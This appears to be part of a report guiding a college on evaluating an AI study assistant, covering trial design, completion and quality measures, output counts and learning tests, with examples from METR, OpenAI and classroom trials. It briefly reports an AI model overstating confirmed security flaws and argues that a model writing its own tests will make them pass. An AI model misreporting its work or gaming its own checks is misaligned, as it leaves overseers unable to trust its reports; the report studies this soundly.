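| Department for Work and Pensions | Users' reports on routine tasks | Reports from colleagues who had not been given a licence |

The college can test how accurate its students' estimates are by repeating the developers' trial on a small scale. It could ask 30 students to list ten coming assignments each and forecast how long each would take with and without the study assistant. A coin toss would decide which assignments they do with it. Students would record when they start and stop, counting time spent writing prompts and checking answers as work time, and at the end they would estimate how much time the assistant had saved them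 per assignment.

If assignments take 100 minutes on average without the assistant and 94 with it, the actual saving is 6 minutes. Students who estimate a saving of 25 minutes have overstated it by 19, and the college should not use their figure in a budget. Nor should it correct other people's estimates by dividing them by four. The people in the experiment by Yu and colleagues overestimated a small saving about sevenfold, while the developers in METR's study reported saving time when they had lost it, so no single correction would have worked for both.

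## Measuring task completion, time and quality

A recorded time is more reliable than a user's estimate, but two groups' times are comparable only if both groups did the same work to the same standard. A student who finishes an essay in half the time with the study assistant may have written a worse essay or chosen an easier question. The college can rule out most of these explanations by making a few decisions before anyone starts work.

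### Fixing the tasks

The college should list every task before students are randomly assigned to do it with or without the assistant, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did. Otherwise, students who know they have the assistant may pick a harder essay question because they expect help, which would make the assistant look slow.

For each task, the list should give the expected time without the assistant, what counts as finished, and a time limit. The evaluator can use the expected times to correct for chance differences in difficulty between the tasks done with the assistant and those done without it, as METR did. Choosing tasks at random from last term's assignments is fairer than picking them by hand, because a seller would pick tasks that suit its product.

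Each task should stay in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the student doesn't use the assistant when it is available. Students will sometimes ignore it, often because the task is easy. Moving those tasks to the group without the assistant would add easy tasks to that group and make the assistant look worse than it is. Leaving them in place measures the effect of making the assistant available, which is the option the college is deciding on.

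Students in the comparison group may use a different assistant. If half of them do, the trial partly compares two assistants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use language models for laboratory work with novices who had only ordinary internet resources. They blocked language models on the second group's computers and network, and asked about AI use at the end. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. A college can't block every chatbot on students' phones, but it can ask the same question.

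### Deciding what counts as finished

People and AI systems both report work as finished when it isn't, so the definition of a completed task should not depend on their word. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a test of Anthropic's model Mythos on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The model reported five security flaws as confirmed, but curl's maintainers reviewed them and accepted only one.

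Three definitions are common, and each can go wrong.

| The task is finished when | Advantage | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests pass | Cheap, and the same for everyone | Weak tests accept wrong work, and faulty tests reject correct work |
| A reviewer accepts the work | Covers qualities that no test can check | Reviewers differ in strictness and may know who had AI |
| A database holds the right entry | Checks the result and ignores what anyone said about it | One small error can make a nearly complete job count as a failure |

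The reliability of automatic tests depends on how well they are written, even though they seem the most objective of these measures. Michels and colleagues cite an audit of 30 leading AI agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real problems from open-source software. About one in five of the solutions that passed the tests were wrong. Correct solutions can also fail. OpenAI audited 138 problems in a later version of the benchmark, all of which one of its models could not solve consistently, and found serious defects in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4 percent of them.

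An assistant should not write the tests that decide whether its own work is finished. Michels and colleagues argue that a model aiming for a passing result will write tests that its own code will pass. It is safer for the evaluator to write the tests in advance, keep them hidden from the assistant, and have a person review a sample of the work that passes.

The evaluator also has to choose when to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A count of finished papers on the day of release would have included the three that were withdrawn. With software, evaluators should wait a few weeks and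 count a change as finished only if nobody has had to undo or repair it. The wait must be the same for both groups.

### Setting a standard and grading blind

Speed and quality trade off, so an evaluator who measures only one can get a misleading answer. One solution is to set a quality standard and measure the time until the work meets it. Suppose that students with the assistant take 40 minutes to draft a report and 30 minutes to correct it, while students without it take 60 minutes to draft and 5 to correct. Drafting is 20 minutes faster with the assistant, but the whole task takes 5 minutes longer. If the reports written with the assistant also take longer to review, the total should include the reviewer's extra time, even though the students don't notice it.

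The other solution is to give everyone the same amount of time and compare the quality of their work. This suits exams and workshops, where the time is already fixed.

Graders need a specific standard. "A good essay" is too subjective, whereas two graders can separately check whether an essay "answers the question set, cites only sources that exist and contains no factual errors". Accuracy needs its own check because polished writing can hide mistakes. Michels and colleagues cite research by Kang and colleagues on comments that early language models wrote to explain code. About a fifth of the comments contained inaccurate statements, and the usual automatic scores for text quality did not detect them.

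Graders should also not know who had the assistant, since someone who distrusts AI may mark its users down. The college can do this in four steps:

1. Remove names and leftover chatbot text, and put all the work in the same template.
2. Mix the two groups' work in random order.
3. Have two people grade some of the same pieces independently, to see how far they agree.
4. Afterwards, ask the graders to guess which pieces involved the assistant.

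If the graders' guesses about which work involved AI are right about half the time, the graders could not tell. If the guesses are right 80 percent of the time, the marks may partly reflect the graders' opinions of AI, and the specific checks for facts and sources should count for more than the overall impression.

### Counting abandoned tasks

Some people will give up, and how the evaluator counts them can reverse the result. Suppose the college assigns 100 tasks with a limit of 120 minutes each:

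| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned | 50 | 50 |
| Tasks finished | 45 | 35 |
| Average time, finished tasks only | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Average time, counting each unfinished task as 120 minutes | 66 minutes | 74.5 minutes |

Students with the assistant were 8.5 minutes faster when unfinished tasks were counted as taking the full time limit. Counting only finished tasks makes the assistant seem to slow students down, because students without it gave up on more of the hard tasks, so the ones they finished were easier on average.

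But that figure depends on the 120-minute limit, because some of the unfinished tasks would have taken much longer. The college should set the limit before the trial and always report the completion rates (90 and 70 percent here) alongside the times. It can also compare medians, treating unfinished tasks as the slowest. If more than half of the tasks in each group are finished, the median doesn't depend on how long the unfinished ones would have taken.

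In the laboratory trial, the rule for handling dropouts determined whether one result was statistically significant. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, so work they left undone counted against their group. On one task, 68.8 percent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059). Among only the people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, so a researcher who was free to choose the analysis after seeing the data could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result.

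The main analysis is the safer of the two. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but dropout could still make them differ, because people whom a frustrating tool had failed to help might be more likely to leave.

### Tasks that almost nobody finishes

If a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without the assistant, the trial can't show whether the assistant helps (a floor effect). The same problem occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds either way (a ceiling effect).

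The main outcome of the laboratory trial was completing a sequence of three tasks within eight weeks. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). These counts are too small to show whether the models made a difference. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With rates this low, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the rate.

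Hong and colleagues had prepared for this by defining an easier milestone for each task, and also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher among people with language models than among those without. The models may therefore have helped people get further, but reaching a late step is only a proxy for finishing, and people with models did not finish the whole sequence more often. They used models from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what novices could do with current ones.

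The college can avoid floor and ceiling effects by trying the tasks on a few students first. If about half of them finish without the assistant, the completion rate has room to rise or fall when students use it. For long assignments, the college should define intermediate stages before the trial starts, because someone who chooses them afterwards can pick the ones where the assistant did well.

### Why output counts mislead

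Employers often skip these decisions and count output instead, because computers record it automatically. In software, they count lines of code, commits (saved changes to the code) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the shared version of a program). Each of these counts can rise without more useful work getting done.

Suppose a team merges 20 pull requests a week, 2 of which repair faults in recent work. After it adopts an AI assistant, it merges 30 a week, but 9 of these are repairs and another 3 exist only because someone split a change into two requests. The team still makes 18 useful changes a week, although it merges 50 percent more pull requests. Lines of code are even easier to inflate, because an assistant can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50.

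Output counts also miss work that moves to other people. Michels and colleagues describe records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' output gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. The review also reports a 441 percent rise in code-review time, based on team records. Nobody randomised these teams, so AI may not be the only cause, but a company that counted only pull requests would have missed the extra reviewing.

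Some counts are good evidence only of how much people use AI. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, and Google's chief executive has said that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Those researchers presumably did not become 50 times as productive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the amount of code the company's teams write as easy to measure but hard to interpret.

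The same goes for a college that counts essays submitted or words written. An output count is more useful when it includes only items that meet a standard, such as pull requests that a reviewer accepted and nobody had to repair within a month, and when the evaluator also records the time other people spent on each item.

### METR's second experiment

Even a careful trial can go wrong if people don't want to work without the assistant. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with open-source developers, using newer AI tools and the same basic design as its earlier trial. METR (2026) reported in February that 57 developers, 10 from the earlier trial and 47 new ones, had submitted more than 800 tasks.

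For the returning developers, the estimated change in task time with AI was −18 percent (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent). For the new developers, it was −4 percent (−15 to +9 percent). Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time, so both estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. The signs are easy to misread, and Michels and colleagues describe the result for the original developers as essentially unchanged since the first trial, although it went from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less.

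METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because developers influenced which work entered the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work for the study.

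The effect of withholding tasks is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, so the average saving is

(6 × 10 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 30 percent.

If the developer withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps most, the average over the remaining eight is

(6 × 10 + 2 × 60) / 8 = 22.5 percent.

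Withholding all four would bring it down to 10 percent. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only assigns the tasks that developers submit. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way wouldn't help either.

An evaluator who knows what share of tasks people withheld can work out how much those tasks might change the overall saving. If w is that share, s is the saving on the submitted tasks and u is the saving on the withheld ones, the overall saving is (1 − w)s + wu. In the example, w is 0.2 and s is 22.5 percent, so the overall saving would be 18 percent if u were zero and 36 percent if u were 90 percent. METR's survey gives the share of developers who withheld tasks, but not the share of tasks withheld, so this calculation isn't possible for its experiment. A college running a similar trial should ask students to log every eligible task, including the ones they decide not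 to submit.

### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Withheld tasks make the sample unrepresentative, but the comparison within it is still fair, so 22.5 percent is the correct average for the eight tasks the developer submitted. Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison itself. Some of METR's developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one completed none of those tasks. If they mostly dropped the long ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be unusually short, and the estimated time saving from AI would be too small.

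Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks and people, but it means that work completed in the same amount of time was not always of the same quality.

The time records became unreliable when developers used agents, which can work on a task for a while without supervision. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent on task A, works on task B for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking A. Task A took 65 minutes from start to finish, but the developer worked on it for only 25. If the developer records 65 minutes for A and 40 for B, the recorded times add up to 105 minutes, although only 65 minutes passed.

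The evaluator has to specify whether to record elapsed time, which is the right measure for someone who needs the result by noon, or how much of the developer's attention the task takes, which is the right measure for someone who pays the developer by the hour. The two can differ when a developer runs several agents at once, which is no longer rare. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

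METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, because the missing developers were the ones who expected the most from AI, and the missing tasks were the ones on which it was expected to help most. That is plausible, but high expectations are weak evidence of large savings, as the developers in its first trial had shown. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect of AI had grown.

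### Weighing the remedies

METR lists several ways to improve this design. The most direct is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay participants more, so that they accept working without AI. The pay cut may have made the problem worse, so restoring the pay would probably help. But short experiments leave out long projects, and participants will probably need to be paid more to give up AI as they come to depend on it.

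Giving every developer the same fixed tasks prevents them from withholding tasks they dislike. It also makes the study less realistic, because they work on problems that someone else chose, perhaps in code they have never seen. They could still refuse to join or give up halfway.

A third design assigns each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. Working on several tasks at once also distorts the results less, because the evaluator can compare how much acceptable work each person finishes in a month. However, a month without AI is harder to accept than a few tasks without it, so more people would refuse. The estimate would also be much less precise, because developers differ greatly in speed and 57 developers provide only 57 units to compare, however many tasks each one does.

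METR also plans to use data from ordinary work, where nobody has to give up AI. These data can show how people use AI, but people choose when to use it, so the tasks done with and without it are not comparable. METR may also combine carefully worded questionnaires with records of how people spend their time, though it acknowledges the biases in self-reports. It continues to test agents working alone, which avoids the problem of unwilling participants but leaves out the time people spend giving instructions and checking results.

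Fixed tasks are the best choice for the college, because it would lose much less realism by using them than METR would. Students on a course already do the same set assignments, and they lose marks if they withhold one. For each assignment, the college could randomly choose which half of the class may use the assistant, then swap the halves on the next one so that nobody goes without it all term.

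### OpenAI's completion rates

Developers of AI systems also publish completion rates, and buyers should ask the same questions about them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September report of the same name, estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks that its own staff had given them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents needed no human intervention on these shares of tasks:

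| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks from working researchers, which is an advantage over most benchmarks, but the hours are estimates because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. In its September report, OpenAI judged success with an AI classifier that looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the details may have changed.

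Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can greatly distort the completion rate. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks to agents, and the outcome of 300 is unclear. If the agents complete 322 of the other 700, the rate for those tasks is 46 percent. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32 percent, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 62 percent, if they all succeeded. A buyer should therefore ask how many tasks the developer excluded and whether people checked a sample of the classifier's labels.

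OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring grew to 70 percent of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 63 percent even if agents got no better at either job. The rate could also understate progress if researchers began to delegate harder tasks within each band.

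The completion rate alone doesn't show how much time the agents saved, or whether they saved any, because delegating a task takes time even when the agent fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher T minutes, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher has to do the task from scratch whenever it fails, the average saving is pT − c. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46 percent, delegation saves time only if c is below 83 minutes. With 20 minutes of instructing and checking, it saves an average of 63 minutes per task, and with 90 minutes it loses 7. The real threshold may be higher, because failed attempts are often partly useful.

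The completion rate also doesn't measure the price or value of the work. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. A completed task may contribute little to the research, and The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

Completion rates from different companies are not comparable unless the definitions match. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46 percent is the share of tasks that agents finished without help, out of those researchers had chosen to give them.

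## Measuring learning with tests taken without the assistant

A student who hands in an excellent problem set done with the study assistant may have learned the method or may have copied the assistant's work. The college can't distinguish the two by timing the work and grading it blind, because both measure how well the student performs with the assistant. To measure how much students have learned, the college has to test what they can do without it.

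### Maths classes at a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran the best-known trial of this kind at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. (The journal PNAS published it in 2025.) Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. Every session had the same parts:

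1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems.
3. Students took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

Only the second part differed between groups. The school had placed students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers excluded from their main analysis. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with notes and a textbook. Others could also use a plain chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and a direction to give hints but never the full answer. Graders from outside the school marked both the practice work and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

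| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The AI rows add each version's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences, to the average of the textbook group.)

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Because the average exam score was low, the 17 percent drop amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, an effect size of −0.19. The evidence of harm is good, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 marks, and a simpler comparison specified in advance gave a loss of 3.5 marks.

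Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but no better on the exam, so the tutor avoided the harm without measurably improving learning. A college that looked only at practice scores would have preferred either kind of AI to the textbook.

Bastani and colleagues found that students using plain GPT-4 most often pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and concluded that they had used it as a "crutch". The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's mistakes had caused the harm. When they asked the plain version for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But they found no evidence that students did especially badly on the exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 often got wrong, as they should have if wrong methods had misled them. A more accurate model would therefore not necessarily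 remove the harm, since students can copy correct answers too. The trial doesn't show which feature of the guarded tutor prevented the harm, because that version both had the solutions and withheld them.

Students also answered a short survey after each exam. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not rate their learning or exam performance lower than the textbook group did, although their marks were lower. Those who had used the guarded tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group did, although their marks were no higher. A researcher with only the survey would have missed the harm from plain GPT-4 and seen a benefit from the guarded tutor that the marks don't support.

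Students took the exam straight after the practice, so this trial shows what they retained for the rest of a lesson but not what they still knew a month later.

### The steps of a learning test

The college can test its study assistant as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the assistant, give all students a test on the material (a pre-test).
2. Draw lots to decide who studies with the assistant. The others study the same material with whatever they would otherwise use.
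3. At the end, give everyone a supervised test without the assistant (a post-test), using new questions of similar difficulty.
4. Some weeks later, give everyone another unaided test without warning (a delayed test).

A large randomised trial can give a fair answer without a pre-test, because random assignment makes the groups similar. But a pre-test makes the estimate more precise and helps researchers see which kinds of students dropped out. The delayed test matters because an advantage that lasts only a day is little help to a student whose exam is months away.

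### Raw gain and normalised gain

A student's raw gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score. This treats a rise from 90 to 95 as smaller than a rise from 50 to 65, although the first student had only 10 marks left to gain. Normalised gain allows for this by dividing the raw gain by the marks still available:

(post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

The KnowChat researchers used this formula for their maths sessions. On a test out of 100, it gives results like these:

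| Pre-test | Post-test | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 95 | 90 | −5 | −1.00 |
| 20 | 15 | −5 | −0.06 |

The last two students each lost 5 marks, but the normalised loss is sixteen times as large for the one who started at 95. Normalised gain is undefined for a student who starts at 100, because the formula divides by zero.

A few strong students can distort a group's average normalised gain. Suppose one student's score rises from 20 to 60, a normalised gain of 0.50, and another's falls from 95 to 90, a gain of −1.00. Their average normalised gain is −0.25, which suggests a decline, although their average score rose from 57.5 to 75. Applying the formula to those two average scores instead gives 0.41. Published studies use both methods, so readers need to know which one a study used.

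For comparing two groups, it is safer to fit an equation to the post-test scores:

post = α + βA + γ × pre

Here A is 1 for students with the assistant and 0 for the others, and β is the difference in post-test scores between students with and without the assistant who had the same pre-test score. A mistake near the top of the scale counts no more than a mistake anywhere else. However, if half the class scores above 90 on the pre-test, no formula helps, and the college would need a harder test.

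### Why a gain needs a control group

Suppose the seller reports that students who used the study assistant improved from 50 to 65. The college runs its own trial and gets the same result, but its control group improves from 50 to 62. The assistant's effect is the difference between the two gains, which is 3 points. If the standard deviation of scores is 12, the effect size is 3/12, or 0.25. Dividing the seller's 15 points by 12 would give 1.25, which is five times too large.

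Control groups often improve substantially. *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* describes a study in Sri Lanka in which the median score rose from 4 to 7 both for students who used AI with a tutor's guidance and for the comparison group. The guided-AI students rated their satisfaction at 3.91 out of 5. Their average gain was slightly larger than the comparison group's (effect size 0.36), but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.144).

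The college can't subtract a standard amount for this, because some control groups hardly improve. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got ChatGPT's hints on maths problems gained 17 percent and those who got no help gained 1.85 percent.

Part of a control group's gain is real learning from ordinary study. Another part may be a practice effect, in which people do better on a second test because the first one showed them the format and the kind of question to expect. Using new questions in the second test reduces this effect, and comparing the results with those of a control group that took the same tests removes most of what remains.

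Regression to the mean can also raise scores without any teaching. Suppose a class averages 60 on the pre-test, and the college gives the assistant to the weakest students, who averaged 40. Some of them really are weak, but others had a bad day. If the two tests are equally hard and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the best forecast of a student's second score is

60 + 0.6 × (first score − 60).

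That gives 48 for the weakest students, so they would improve by 8 points without any help. A control group drawn from the same weak students would improve by the same amount.

These problems make some impressive results hard to interpret. Adkins, of Cornerstone University in Michigan, gave 50 students on academic probation one exam before they studied with ChatGPT and an equivalent exam afterwards. Their scores rose by far more than random variation would explain (p < 0.001), but that doesn't rule out other explanations. The study had no control group, and the students had already taken one exam of the same kind. Some had probably ended up on probation after an unusually bad term and would have recovered anyway.

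### Dropout and tests that match the lesson

Dropout can bias a learning trial, as it can a trial of task completion. Suppose 50 students start with the assistant and would average 60 on the post-test. If the 10 weakest, who would have averaged 40, get frustrated and leave, the remaining 40 students average 65, and the assistant looks 5 points better than it is. The college should report how many students are missing from each group and compare their pre-test scores. In the Turkish trial, about 12 percent of students were absent from an average session, but the rates were similar in all three groups.

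A test based closely on a lesson usually detects more learning than a broad one, because it covers everything the students practised. The comparison is fair if both groups practised the same things, as they did in Turkey, but not if the seller builds the test from the assistant's own exercises, which the control group has never seen.

To avoid this, the college can ask a teacher who has not seen those exercises to write the questions from the syllabus. Some questions should resemble the practised problems, and others should require students to use the same idea in an unfamiliar setting. Reporting scores for the two kinds separately shows whether students learned the method or only how to answer a familiar type of question.

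### A Harvard physics course

Trials that follow most of these steps still get different results. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class built around active problem-solving. In the first week, one group of students learned about surface tension in class while another learned about it from the tutor at home. The next week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow.

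According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students from the same starting level averaged 4.4 on the post-test after using the tutor and 3.6 after the class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the published report of the trial, adds that students learned more in less time with the tutor and said they felt more engaged and motivated. Kestin and Miller had both worked on the earlier Harvard experiment in which students felt they learned more from lectures but actually learned less. In this trial, both the students' feelings and their scores were better with the tutor.

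The tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. KQED reports that it encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, used the same activities as the class, and had the feedback notes Kestin planned to use in class. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a carefully built AI lesson can teach the same material better than a good class, but weak evidence about how much students learn when they do homework with whatever chatbot they have.

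### Ordinary ChatGPT at Middlebury College

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI tools, including a ChatGPT account provided for the study. The others could use the web without AI. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards and another about a week later.

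| Questions answered correctly | Control group | Added by access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 30.6% | |
| Straight afterwards | 56.3% | 6.7 points |
| About a week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

The control group gained almost 26 points, so comparing the AI group's scores before and after would have overstated the effect of AI almost fivefold. The gap between the groups shrank by a quarter from the first later test to the second, but the effect size was 0.27 on both because the standard deviation also fell, from about 25 points to about 19. The second test had ten questions instead of five, and luck has less influence on a longer test. The constant effect size therefore doesn't mean that students forgot nothing.

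These figures describe the effect of having access to AI. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used the ChatGPT account. If access made no difference to the rest, the average effect on those who used it was about 6.7/0.67, or 10 points.

Some of the first gain may be due to cheating. Proctors' notes and students' own admissions showed that about 5 percent of the control group broke the rules on the test, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI while studying. Rule-breakers scored 17.4 points more than the others. Multiplying the difference in cheating rates by the difference in scores gives a rough upper limit of 2.2 points for the effect of cheating, about a third of the gain. Students who are used to having an assistant may be more tempted to consult it, so the college should supervise the test closely.

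Students with access to AI enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points out of 10, and 88 percent of users called AI helpful. But when students rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10, access to AI made a difference of only 0.02 points, even though the test showed that it had increased their knowledge.

After the second test, students estimated how many questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. Those allowed to use AI believed on average that it had added 3.8 percentage points to their scores, close to the measured 5.1. The control group thought it would have added 25.2 points. Using AI seems to have made students' estimates more realistic, unlike in the trials of time saved. These are averages, so individual students may still have misjudged how much AI helped them. Both groups also underestimated their own scores by about 14 points.

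### A programming course in Munich

At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Patrick Bassner and colleagues compared two kinds of AI with none in a 90-minute programming exercise. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes the groups. One used Iris, a tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions. Another used ChatGPT, which would supply a complete answer, and the third had only ordinary web resources. TUM's *Study Results* gives these average scores:

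| | Number of students | Score on the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88 | 71.8% |
| Iris | 91 | 57.5% |
| No AI | 96 | 29.9% |

The effect size for ChatGPT over no AI was 1.10, which is large. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly on tests of knowledge and code comprehension. All three groups had improved since the pre-test.

This result doesn't show that AI had no effect on learning. With about 90 students in each group, the trial could estimate an effect size only to within roughly 0.3 in either direction, so it could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one at Middlebury or a loss as large as the one in Turkey. The analysis also kept only 275 of the 452 participants after data-quality checks. Such checks can be reasonable, but removing almost 40 percent of the participants could easily have made the groups less comparable.

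Students rated ChatGPT easier to use than Iris (4.36 against 3.97 out of 5) and more helpful for solving problems in the exercise (4.08 against 3.49). TUM calls this a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress conceals weaker learning. The ratings didn't predict learning, but test results did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and Iris, so the trial doesn't show that the students who preferred ChatGPT learned less.

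In an earlier survey in three TUM courses, half of the respondents agreed that Iris had improved their understanding of programming concepts. Only 121 of the 1,655 enrolled students answered, and all 121 had sent Iris at least ten messages. The later trial found no significant advantage for Iris on the knowledge test, but it covered only a 90-minute exercise, while the survey covered much longer use.

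### Why the trials disagree

The table sets the results side by side, with the students' own opinions in the last column.

| | What the AI did | Comparison group | Unaided test | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Answered on request | Textbook and notes | Worse, by 0.19 | Did not think they had learned less |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Gave hints | Textbook and notes | No detectable difference | Thought they had done better on the exam |
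| Kestin and colleagues | Led a prepared lesson | Active class | Better | More engaged and motivated |
| Contractor and Reyes | Answered on request | Web without AI | Better, by 0.27 | Enjoyed it more, felt no more knowledgeable |
| TUM, ChatGPT | Answered on request | Web without AI | No significant difference | Easier and more helpful than Iris |
| TUM, Iris | Gave hints | Web without AI | No significant difference | More motivated than without AI |

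Two tutors that gave hints produced no measurable gain, while unrestricted ChatGPT produced one at Middlebury. So the common conclusion from the Turkish trial, that students learn from hints but not from answers, can't be the whole explanation.

Students can use an unrestricted chatbot in different ways. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read students' ChatGPT conversations, and classed 49 percent of users as working with the AI, such as by asking it to explain concepts, and 32 percent as having it do the work for them. While they had AI, the second group wrote better essays than the control group, by an effect size of 0.54. A week later, when they wrote without it, the advantage was 0.02. Their advantage on the knowledge test fell from 0.33 to 0.19, while that of the students who worked with the AI fell from 0.44 to 0.29. The estimates of 0.19 and 0.29 are too imprecise to tell apart,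 and students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

*Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern from field data and two laboratory experiments. Students learned more when they asked for explanations and less when they asked for solutions. Being able to copy and paste encouraged them to ask for solutions. Access to AI also made students think they had progressed more, even after the researchers accounted for their actual progress.

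Study time may explain some of the disagreement too. At Middlebury, both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In the programming experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), people without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one task, while those with AI spent 5.9. Those without AI then did better on a memory test (effect size 0.71), and the gap remained 48 hours later. Just after the session, 85 percent of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48 percent of those with AI. With only 55 participants, the exact figures are uncertain, but people with AI may have learned less because they spent less time on the task.

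Contractor and Reyes accept that their result concerns learning in a fixed amount of time, and that students who use AI to finish early could learn less overall. The college should therefore record how long both groups study. If students with the assistant learn as much in half the time, they benefit, but a test score alone wouldn't show it.

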